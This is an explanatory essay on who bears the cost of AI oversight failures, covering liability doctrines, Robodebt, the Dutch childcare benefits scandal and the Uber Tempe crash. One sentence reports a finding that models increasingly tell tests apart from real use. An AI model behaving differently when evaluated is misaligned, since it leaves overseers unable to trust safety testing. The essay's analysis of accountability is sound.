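# Who pays when AI oversight fails: the people who choose, the people who are harmed, and the public

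## How the cost of an AI failure is divided

When an AI system fails, the loss may fall on the company that built it, but it often falls on a patient, a borrower, a passer-by or the public treasury. Liability law determines who must compensate whom, and insurance, contracts and public spending then shift the cost further. Economists call a loss an external cost when it falls on people other than the one whose decision led to it. The usual textbook example is factory smoke. In AI, external costs arise when a company or public body makes a bad choice about how to train, test or supervise a system and other people suffer as a result. An oversight failure is a harm that those responsible for the system could have prevented by testing, monitoring or correcting it better, or by shutting it down.

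### The parties and their choices

The developer trains an AI model or builds a system around one. The deployer puts the system to use on or for other people, as a hospital does with diagnostic software or a welfare office with a fraud detector. One company can be both. The user gives the system its instructions. A bystander does none of these things but is harmed, like a pedestrian hit by an automated car. Taxpayers pay when the deployer is a government, or when victims with no other source of money turn to public hospitals and benefits. The decision-maker in a given failure is the company or public body that chose the training data, objective, safeguards or use at issue.

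The AI system itself bears none of the loss. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, contrasts a human operator, who knows that a reckless shortcut may end a career, with an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running code with little step-by-step human direction. The agent has no career to lose, so legal pressure can change its behaviour only through what an organisation does beforehand: how much access it grants, which actions need approval and what records it keeps.

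*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) sorts the human choices behind an AI system into five layers.

| Layer | What people choose | Who usually chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | The measure that training raises or lowers, such as user approval or prediction error | Investors, developer |
| 1. Training | Data, model design, and the feedback that shapes behaviour | Developer |
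| 2. Deployment | Purpose, audience, standing instructions, safeguards, warnings | Provider or deployer |
| 3. Use | Prompts and instructions, including deliberate misuse | User |
| 4. Later duty of care | Watching for harm and correcting it | User or operator |

Hilbert's central argument is that responsibility follows human choices through all five. Before training can begin, someone must choose an objective for the program to optimise, even in "unsupervised" learning, where nobody labels the data. Other people then select the data, the audience and the safeguards. Using one model to score another's answers during training lengthens this chain of choices but doesn't break it. The chain would break only if a system replaced its own objective with one that didn't derive from any human input, and Hilbert holds that no existing system can do this.

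In this account, each party's responsibility depends on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert compares developers to makers of dice. The maker of a one-faced die knows what will come up. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not any particular roll, yet can still predict that five equal rolls in a row will sometimes happen, and can warn buyers if such a run would do damage. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is like a die with an astronomical number of sides. Its developer shaped the odds but did not choose the words that a given user reads.

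Responsibility can also move between layers. Hilbert imagines a chatbot that does not connect a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a particular school's map and nearby gun shops. If the firm that designed the chat interface had removed the memory between turns and added no safeguards, that firm would bear most of the responsibility, and the developer of the underlying model would bear less.

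However, an unbroken chain of choices cannot show how much of a loss each party owes, because the same chain stands behind every output, harmless or harmful. Hilbert concedes much of this. When one company supplies data, another trains the base model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it, he writes, proving each one's contribution is difficult. He proposes dividing liability by how far each party's intention shaped the harmful output, but gives no unit for measuring this. He takes American law on the clean-up of polluted sites as a working model because it makes contributors prove the limits of their own shares. Responsibility for the last layer is also unsettled, because his summary of the layers gives the later duty of care to users and operators, but elsewhere in the article he expects companies to monitor their products after release.

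AI agents make it harder to tell where choices are made. Organisations usually assign responsibility at identifiable decisions, but Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes how an agent may combine several decisions into one continuous sequence. By the time a person sees the result, it may be too late to intervene.

### Why a firm skips a test worth its price

How the cost of an AI failure is divided affects how much a firm spends to prevent one. Suppose a failure would cost $1 billion and has a 10% chance of happening. Another round of testing would cost $20 million and cut the chance to 5%. Expected harm, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, would drop from $100 million to $50 million, so society would spend $20 million to save $50 million.

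If the firm expects to pay only 30% of any loss, the test cuts its expected bill from $30 million to $15 million but costs $20 million. The firm skips the test and comes out $5 million ahead, while everyone else's expected loss is $35 million higher than if the firm had run it.

In general, a test is worth its price to the firm when *s* × Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *s* is the share of the loss that the firm expects to pay, Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of failure, *L* is the loss and *C* is the price of the test. With these figures, the test is worth its price only if the firm expects to pay more than 40% of the loss. The firm can end up paying only 30% without any court setting that share. If half the injured people bring a claim, three quarters of those win, and the winners collect 80% of what they lost, the firm pays 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 30%.

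Damage to its reputation can still give a firm a reason to test. If the firm would also lose more than $100 million in business after a failure, cutting the risk of failure by five percentage points saves it more than $5 million on average, which is enough to cover the shortfall.

The example also assumes that testing works. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. If the $20 million cut the chance of harm only from 10% to 9%, it would save $10 million in expected harm, and even a firm that paid for every loss would have no financial reason to spend the money.

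### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence law, a party is liable only if it is proven to have failed to take reasonable care. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab distinguishes negligence from reckless disregard, which means ignoring known risks or evidence of harm. American courts often draw on a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Under that formula, refusing to spend $20 million to prevent $50 million of expected harm is negligent.

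The $15 million saving assumes that the firm pays its 30% whether or not it tested. Under a negligence rule, a firm that tested and could prove its care would owe nothing if an accident still happened. Testing would then cut its expected bill from $30 million to zero, so the test would be worth buying. This depends on courts finding out when a firm has skipped the test. It also depends on how they treat causation. If the firm pays only for accidents that the test would have stopped, the saving falls back to $15 million.

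Strict liability makes a party liable for harm it caused, without proof that it was careless. Owners of wild animals have long been subject to it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, favour it for a range of harms with many contributors. They would place it on whoever is best positioned to prevent the harm, since that party then has a reason to take extraordinary care. But a firm that did everything right would still have to pay. In the example, it would buy the test and also pay for the remaining $50 million of expected harm. It would pass some of that cost on to customers, and if it could not, it might withhold a useful product. In the 1990s, the software industry used a related argument to persuade the US Congress that legal burdens would stifle a young business.

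Product liability makes the maker of a defective product liable for the harm it causes. American courts applied it to a car with a faulty wooden wheel in 1916 and to an exploding Coca-Cola bottle in 1944, two of the cases Hilbert cites. It falls between the other two rules. The victim has to show a defect, and for design defects many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, which uses much of the same reasoning as negligence.

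Product liability is hard to apply to AI. Courts disagree about whether a chatbot's words are a product. Product liability also requires a defect that existed at the time of sale, but a deployer may remove a model's safeguards months later. In that case, Hilbert would reduce the developer's liability and raise the deployer's.

### Sharing one award among several parties

When a court finds more than one party at fault, a further rule determines who pays if one of them cannot. For example, a court might assign 1% of the fault for a $100,000 injury to the victim, 1% to a rich defendant and 98% to a defendant who has no money.

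| Rule | Rich defendant pays | Poor defendant pays | Loss left with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $99,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Proportionate liability | $1,000 | $0 | $99,000 |
| Proportionate, with the unpaid part shared out again by fault | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any one liable party. Here the award is $99,000, after deducting the victim's own 1% share of the fault. The rich defendant may then claim $98,000 from the poor one, who cannot pay. Under proportionate liability, each party pays only its own share of the fault. Some American states soften this by dividing an uncollectable share among the remaining parties, including the victim. The victim and the rich defendant were equally at fault, so each would bear half of the missing $98,000.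 Under contributory negligence, an older rule that a few states keep, a victim who was at fault to any degree recovers nothing.

If the rich defendant is a large AI developer and the poor one is a thinly funded start-up that deployed its model, joint and several liability makes the developer pay 99 times its share of the fault. That is hard to defend as fairness between defendants, but it gives the developer a reason to find out who its customers are and whether they carry insurance. Proportionate liability removes that reason, and the developer can then sell to firms that could never pay for the damage they do. Hilbert would use proportionate liability where the defendants' contributions are separable and joint and several liability where they are not. Much of the litigation over AI systems is likely to be about whether the contributions are separable.

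### Why losses stay where they fall

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine involved in deaths and injuries at six sites. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, the US Food and Drug Administration restructured its reporting requirements for such equipment after the accidents. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, found that all four barriers remain in the age of machine learning and are in some respects greater.

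The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is responsible when dozens of people and several companies have worked on a system. Developers now build on general-purpose models and software tools from other firms, and each component adds more contributors. The person closest to an accident often had little part in the decisions that led to it. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. An essay on AIhub adds that these operators also prevent most failures by quietly correcting problems, and that the AI gets the credit.

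Calling an error a bug and blaming the computer are excuses that reinforce each other. Cooper and colleagues imagine a cancer detector that is 94% accurate, so 60 out of 1,000 patients get a wrong result. The engineers can call any one of these errors a bug, which everyone expects of software. If that excuse fails, they can say the system is performing to specification. Either way, the error looks like a natural property of the machine, although people decided that 94% was good enough to put it into use.

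*Ownership without liability* describes an industry that has strong property rights in its products and disclaims responsibility for what they do. Vendors cite trade secrets to refuse outside audits, so the evidence stays with the defendant. Even full access might not be enough, because to prove negligence, a victim has to show what the developer should have done differently inside a model with billions of parameters. Hilbert favours a rebuttable presumption, which a court takes as proved unless the other side disproves it. If a harm fell into a foreseeable category, the court would presume a defect, and the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable safer design existed. This would help victims a good deal, but some companies whose systems were not defective would have to pay damages.

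Many losses never reach a court because each one is too small. If a faulty system overcharges 100,000 customers by $200 each, the total is $20 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $200. A class action, in which one case covers a whole group, can solve this, but only if a court accepts the group as a class, and Cooper and colleagues note that some groups of victims do not qualify. A discriminatory surcharge makes each mortgage only slightly more expensive, but Hilbert cites an estimate that such surcharges cost Black and Latinx borrowers in the United States $765 million a year in extra interest.

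Legal immunity stops other claims at the start. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online platforms from liability for what third parties post. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about social media and a young user, the judge held that this immunity covers publishing decisions but not design decisions. A jury then awarded $6 million against Meta and Google. US appeal courts remain split on how far the immunity extends to algorithmic recommendations. The immunity should matter less for generative AI, because no third party wrote the output. A German court reached a similar conclusion on different grounds in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own expression and rejected the defence that users can check them for themselves.

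Contracts also shift losses, through terms of service that users accept without reading and through indemnities, in which one party promises to cover another's losses or legal claims. Losses also shift when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets and insurance fall short of the damages it owes.

Opinion has moved on how often all this defeats victims. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) judged that plaintiffs had had little success against technology companies in court. A year and a half later, Hilbert saw American courts converging on company responsibility. He has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and four landmark cases are weak evidence of a trend, but the verdict in *K.G.M.* does count against Sharma's more pessimistic view. Both would recognise the separate problem that lawsuits take years, and that even a victim who wins has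 carried the loss in the meantime.

### The responsibility gap

These barriers can prevent compensation even when somebody was plainly at fault. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody may be at fault when a machine that learns causes harm. It holds that people can justly be held responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition because the instructions transfer control from the manufacturer to the operator. If a candle in normal use burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

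A learning machine changes its own rules while it works. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a great deal of money is lost. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the lift had adjusted itself to the building's traffic. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible for a harm. He notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxation and insurance.

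Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there is any such gap. They argue that some harms are blameless and that blame for the rest is indirect, falling on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. Their main concern is whether people have built the machine so that its level of risk is morally acceptable. Matthias's own description of learning by trial and error supports this reply, because he calls errors an unavoidable feature of such systems. A manufacturer who knows this can foresee that long waits will happen, even without foreseeing this one, and can limit how long the lift may ignore a floor. Kiener (2025) goes further and defends the opposite of a gap, an abundance of responsible parties. Courts would then again have to decide each party's share.

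Matthias's argument still holds for harms that occur after everyone has taken reasonable care. In the testing example, this is the $50 million of expected harm that remains after the firm has paid for the test. Under a negligence rule, the victims bear that cost. Strict liability makes the firm pay it, and a public compensation scheme makes taxpayers pay it. Neither requires anyone to be at fault.

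## Automated benefit decisions in the Netherlands and Australia

A government that automates its benefit decisions writes the rules, runs the system and decides who owes it money. If it gets those decisions wrong, taxpayers fund the compensation. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often for whole years, because of small mistakes or a false suspicion of fraud. In Australia, the welfare department unlawfully claimed debts from several hundred thousand people between 2015 and 2019 under a scheme known as Robodebt.

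Only the Dutch system used machine learning, in a model that scored applications by risk. Australia's Robodebt, which affected far more people, applied a fixed rule using simple arithmetic. It averaged a person's income over a period and treated the average as what they had earned each fortnight.

### The Dutch risk model and the all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance, based on the parent's own estimates, and settles the amount later, so a parent whose benefit is corrected downward owes the difference. From 2013 the tax administration's benefits office gave new applications a risk score, using a model trained on past applications labelled correct or incorrect. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so two parents with the same income and childminder could get different scores.

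Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the officials who reviewed these files received no explanation of the score. They started from a suspicion whose basis neither they nor the parents could examine. The parents then had to disprove it with contracts, invoices and proof of payment.

The model affected which parents officials checked, but a separate rule, which involved no machine learning, set the size of the debt. Suppose a year of childcare costs €11,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent must pay the other €1,000 but can prove paying only €900. A proportionate rule would recover about €90. The benefits office recovered the full €10,000, because it read the law as giving no benefit to parents who had not paid their whole share. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading until October 2019.

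Officials also stopped payments to parents whom no model had flagged. In 2014 they cut off families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, because they suspected the agency of fraud. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised how officials had treated more than 200 of these families. Removing nationality from the model would not have helped them or reduced anyone's debt.

Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes, jobs or marriages. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed about 2,000 children of affected parents in care since 2015. But when it compared these families with similar ones, it did not find that the scandal had made such measures more likely. In December 2020 *Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, officials,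 judges and parliament itself, which had called for a hard line on fraud.

### Robodebt's averaging error

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared recipients' declared income with tax records for years before Robodebt. When the two did not match, a compliance officer opened the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment. Under Robodebt, which replaced these reviews, the department identified 866,857 possible overpayments from just three financial years and planned to process most of them online, with as little staff involvement as possible. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the commission's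 overview.

The law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office knew only what an employer had paid over a stated period, which could be the whole financial year. If the recipient did not explain a mismatch, the system divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights in that period.

A hypothetical worker earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, or A$1,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income for those 13 fortnights. If the employer's record covers the whole year, the system divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits. Under a simplified income test, the first A$100 a fortnight does not count and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights,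 or A$2,600, and a 10% penalty brings the demand to A$2,860, although the person owes nothing. If the employer had entered the correct half-year, the system would have assigned A$1,000 to each fortnight of work and nothing to the rest, and calculated no debt.

Income averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay, who seldom need unemployment benefits. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the Royal Commission, pointed out in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

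The department also moved the burden of proof to recipients. It could have asked employers for fortnightly figures, as its officers used to, but it asked recipients to account for pay from as long as five years earlier, although its website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many former recipients had moved and never saw the letters. Others logged in and truthfully confirmed their annual income, and the system averaged that too, without warning them.

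In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that it would average most people's income. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

The department deducted the money from the payments of people who were still on benefits. It sent debt collectors after others or took their tax refunds. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She then could not afford medical care for her daughter. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2026), which represents welfare charities, describes people who sold assets or borrowed to pay debts they did not owe. At least two young men died by suicide after receiving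 Robodebt notices, and their mothers later took part in the legal action.

### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

Unlike the firm in the previous section's example, which saved money by skipping a test, the Australian department did test its method. In 2014 its analysts compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% of the amounts differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but a method that is wrong this often is poor evidence that a particular person owes money.

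In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised it that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a briefing that mentioned the need for a change in the law. By the time the proposal reached Cabinet in March, officials had removed every explicit reference to averaging and added a statement that the way the department assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

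The Royal Commission found that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. By then the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, and newspapers were running many stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but officials gave him misleading explanations, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

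Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won because its members held that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases and did not appeal, but continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not rely on them. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the practice was unlawful, but nobody in government had the draft finalised or acted on it. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone only in November 2019, after two people had taken it to the Federal Court, where a ruling could have covered everyone.

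### What redress has cost

In May 2020 the Australian government announced that it would refund the averaged debts people had paid and cancel the rest. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each. When the Federal Court approved a first class action settlement in 2021, it put the total unlawful demands at about A$1.76 billion, so the government had collected less than half of what it demanded. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the number of people affected at about 450,000.

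The refunds only returned people's own money, years late. Under the first settlement, in 2022, the government also paid A$112 million in compensation, which would be less than A$300 each if shared equally among the 381,000 people. After the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigators, the victims' lawyers appealed and obtained a further A$475 million, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. The table adds these sums to the cost of running and investigating the scheme, using figures from Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

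| Public spending on Robodebt, apart from refunds | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Costs of government agencies | 971 |
| Royal Commission | 30 |
| Compensation paid in 2022 | 112 |
| Compensation approved in 2026 | 475 |
| Claimants' legal costs in the second settlement | 13.5 |
| Administering the second settlement (maximum) | 60 |
| Total | about 1,660 |

The total is close to the A$1.7 billion that the package was supposed to save. The government kept some genuine overpayments that it recovered, but according to Money magazine nobody knows whether they came near the cost of collecting them. The New Daily reports a higher cost to the government, more than A$2.4 billion, but that figure probably includes the refunded or cancelled debts, which were never the government's money. Private debt collectors earned A$11.6 million from the scheme.

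Only people who registered by May 2026 can share in the new settlement. About 125,000 did, an average of A$3,800 each. Victims who choose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment of their losses must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eleven years after the first large wave of debts.

The Netherlands chose much more expensive redress. From late 2020 it offered every parent recognised as a victim at least €30,000, followed by individual compensation for further losses such as damage to health. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that by October 2026 about 70,000 people had applied, 44,000 had been recognised, and the budget was approaching €12 billion. That is about €270,000 for each recognised parent, although the ministry has not yet spent the whole budget, which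 also covers debt relief, family support and staff costs.

Individual assessment is slow. The foundation that hears most victims' accounts and proposes a sum finishes about 300 cases a month, but it would need to finish at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The finance ministry's online desk can make an offer within a month, about three times as fast, yet four out of five victims choose the foundation, perhaps because they do not trust the ministry to judge its own mistakes. Each further year of delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), and some parents are already claiming penalty payments because their cases have taken too long.

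The generous first payment also went to many people who had not been victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people close to the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, that is at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored several internal warnings, and that genuine victims waited longer for help as a result. The ministry will not ask for the money back. A stricter test would have saved much of this money, but parents would again have had to prove their case to the office that had wrongly disbelieved them.

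### Fines paid by the state to the state

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration twice. In December 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the risk model. In April 2022 it fined it another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that named about 270,000 people.

In the Netherlands such fines go to the national treasury, which also finances the tax administration, so the state as a whole lost no money and the victims received none. The two fines together equal about 0.05% of the budget for redress. A larger fine might hurt a department if the finance ministry refused to make up the shortfall, but the department would then have less to spend on the people who depend on it. The regulator's findings were more valuable than its fines because they publicly established that the tax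 administration had broken the law.

Compensation has a similar weakness as a way of holding decision-makers to account. Both states eventually paid large sums for the harm they had caused, but the money came from taxpayers, who include the victims and had no say in the design. The people who made the choices did not pay. Cabinet counted Robodebt's savings in its 2015 budget, and the government of 2026 is paying the larger of the two settlements. A minister considering a risky scheme knows that the savings will appear in this year's accounts and that a successor will probably have to pay for any failure.

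### What happened to ministers and officials

Dutch ministers faced political consequences, though for many of them these were short-lived. Menno Snel, the state secretary in charge of benefits, resigned in December 2019. The whole cabinet followed in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won that election and led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration, which has immunity from prosecution as part of the state, and found no grounds to pursue individual officials.

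Sandra Palmen, a lawyer and one of the officials who warned of the injustice early, is now the state secretary responsible for repairing it. She has had to admit that her ministry held sensitive documents it had not shared with a parliamentary inquiry, and an independent investigation is under way.

In Australia, Morrison became prime minister in 2018, while Robodebt was still running. In 2023 the Royal Commission referred him and five senior public servants to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, in a chapter of its report that stayed sealed until March 2026. The anti-corruption body refused to investigate in June 2024, arguing that the Royal Commission had already explored the facts and that an anti-corruption investigation could not punish anyone, as Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. After its inspector criticised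 how it had made that decision, it reconsidered and began investigating in April 2025.

In March 2026, NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported findings of serious corrupt conduct against two of the six. The investigators found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. They also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. They cleared the other four, including Morrison, and blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice he received was misleading.

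Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The anti-corruption body concluded that it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because a criminal court could not use key admissions from the body's investigation. This is partly because such inquiries can compel people to answer questions, and in return the law limits the use of those answers against them. Australia probably learned more about Robodebt than a criminal trial would have revealed, but it gave up some of its ability to punish those responsible.

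Workplace discipline went a little further. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the civil service, found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times. The commission had little power over those who had already left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended closing this gap by allowing inquiries into former agency heads and disciplinary declarations against former staff.

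### Whether officials should face personal sanctions

Justice Jonathan Beach, who approved the 2026 settlement, criticised officials who were "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. The case for personal sanctions starts from this insulation. Officials usually face no penalty for a failure, and in Robodebt all the pressure came from ministers who wanted quick savings. The prospect of a fine, a demotion or a lost career would give officials a reason to resist that pressure. De Somerville was not surprised that nobody would face charges, and told reporters that this was the culture Australia was breeding. The Greens, an opposition party, called the outcome a "slap on the wrist", according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

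The standard reply is that officials who fear punishment become defensive. They pass routine decisions to their superiors, order legal advice they do not need and put less in writing. They may also choose whichever error is less risky for themselves, even if it is worse for the public. The wrongly recognised Dutch parents may be an example. After a scandal about disbelieving parents, turning a parent away was riskier for an official than paying one who did not qualify. But the need for speed could explain those payments just as well, so the evidence for the reply is thin.

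The concern that penalties make officials defensive is a much better argument against punishing bad judgment than against punishing deception. The two Australian corruption findings concern officials who misled colleagues or an investigator. If that kind of conduct is penalized, a nervous official's safest choice is to pass on the legal advice, and Robodebt would have benefited from more of that defensiveness. Penalizing honest mistakes would be riskier because it would give officials another reason to hide problems they found.

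Sanctions also depend on witnesses coming forward. In July 2026 a staff member at Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services, alleged that she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). If her allegation is true, an official can still face more personal risk for exposing a failure than for keeping quiet about it.

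Other reforms are meant to make concealment harder and do not depend on anyone being found guilty. The Royal Commission recommended that every new policy proposal include any legal advice on whether it needs a change in the law, and that the tribunal publish its important first-level decisions. The government has since changed the budget process and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, and the anti-corruption body considers that these changes should be enough to prevent the same misconduct.

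The Royal Commission also wanted departments to open the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts. That would help outsiders find an error like the one in the A$13,000 example. But the welfare council had explained the averaging problem to the responsible minister in December 2016, and the department kept averaging for almost three more years. The Commission therefore asked the government to consider a body that would monitor and audit automated decisions. Its recommendation does not mention a power to switch a system off.

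## Car crashes under automation: the driver or the maker

When a partly automated car hits someone, the company that designed the system and the person who was supposed to watch it can each blame the other. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and prosecutors charged only the employee in the driver's seat. In April 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot switched on killed a woman standing beside a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, and a jury later ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

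The two cars had different degrees of automation, but both designs relied on a human as the last safeguard. Uber's experimental system did all the driving on a mapped route while an employee sat ready to take over. Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, steers within a lane and adjusts the speed but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road.

### How the Tempe crash happened

The fullest account of the Tempe crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

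Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at 44 mph. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. Even under Uber's limits on how hard the system could brake, the car needed only about 135 feet to stop from that speed.

The system failed to predict her path, so it did not brake. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian might try to cross away from a crosswalk.

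The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act. But it did not alert her until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late to help. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had looked down for about five seconds before glancing up. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

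### Uber's choices

Uber had made several choices that left the operator as almost the only protection against a collision. It reversed most of them before it resumed testing in December 2018.

| Uber's choice before the crash | Reason or circumstances | What Uber changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back braking for one second in an emergency | Fear of violent braking after false alarms | Removed the delay |
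| Brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely | The operator was expected to intervene | The system also brakes hard to soften an impact |
| Switch off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving | The two systems' radars could interfere and their brake commands could conflict | Changed its radar frequency and settled with Volvo which system takes priority |
| Put one operator in each car, where there had been two | A new tablet simplified note-taking, and Uber could run more cars | Put two people in each car again |
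| Seldom review video of the operators | Managers usually checked only after someone reported a violation | Installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away |
| Have no safety division or dedicated safety manager | The head of operations had those duties | Created a separate safety department |

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements to estimate what its emergency braking would have done. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the braking might have avoided her in fewer cases. Still, Uber solved the technical conflict between the two systems within nine months of the crash, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

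Uber also knew that its operators used their phones while supervising the cars. Its managers seldom looked at the videos, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's footage before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode and had received a performance reward. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, which safety researchers call automation complacency. Removing the second person from the car made this more dangerous, because a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed that the operator was watching a television show.

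Public authorities had not required Uber to plan for any of this. Arizona let companies test automated cars without applying for permission, and the federal government only invited them to submit a safety assessment. The NTSB listed the state's weak oversight among the crash's contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

### Who bore the consequences in Tempe

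Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. The family did not have to wait years for a judgment, but the public never learned how much Uber paid. Even if the case had gone to trial, the court might not have been able to consider all of the safety board's work, because federal law bars the board's accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages.

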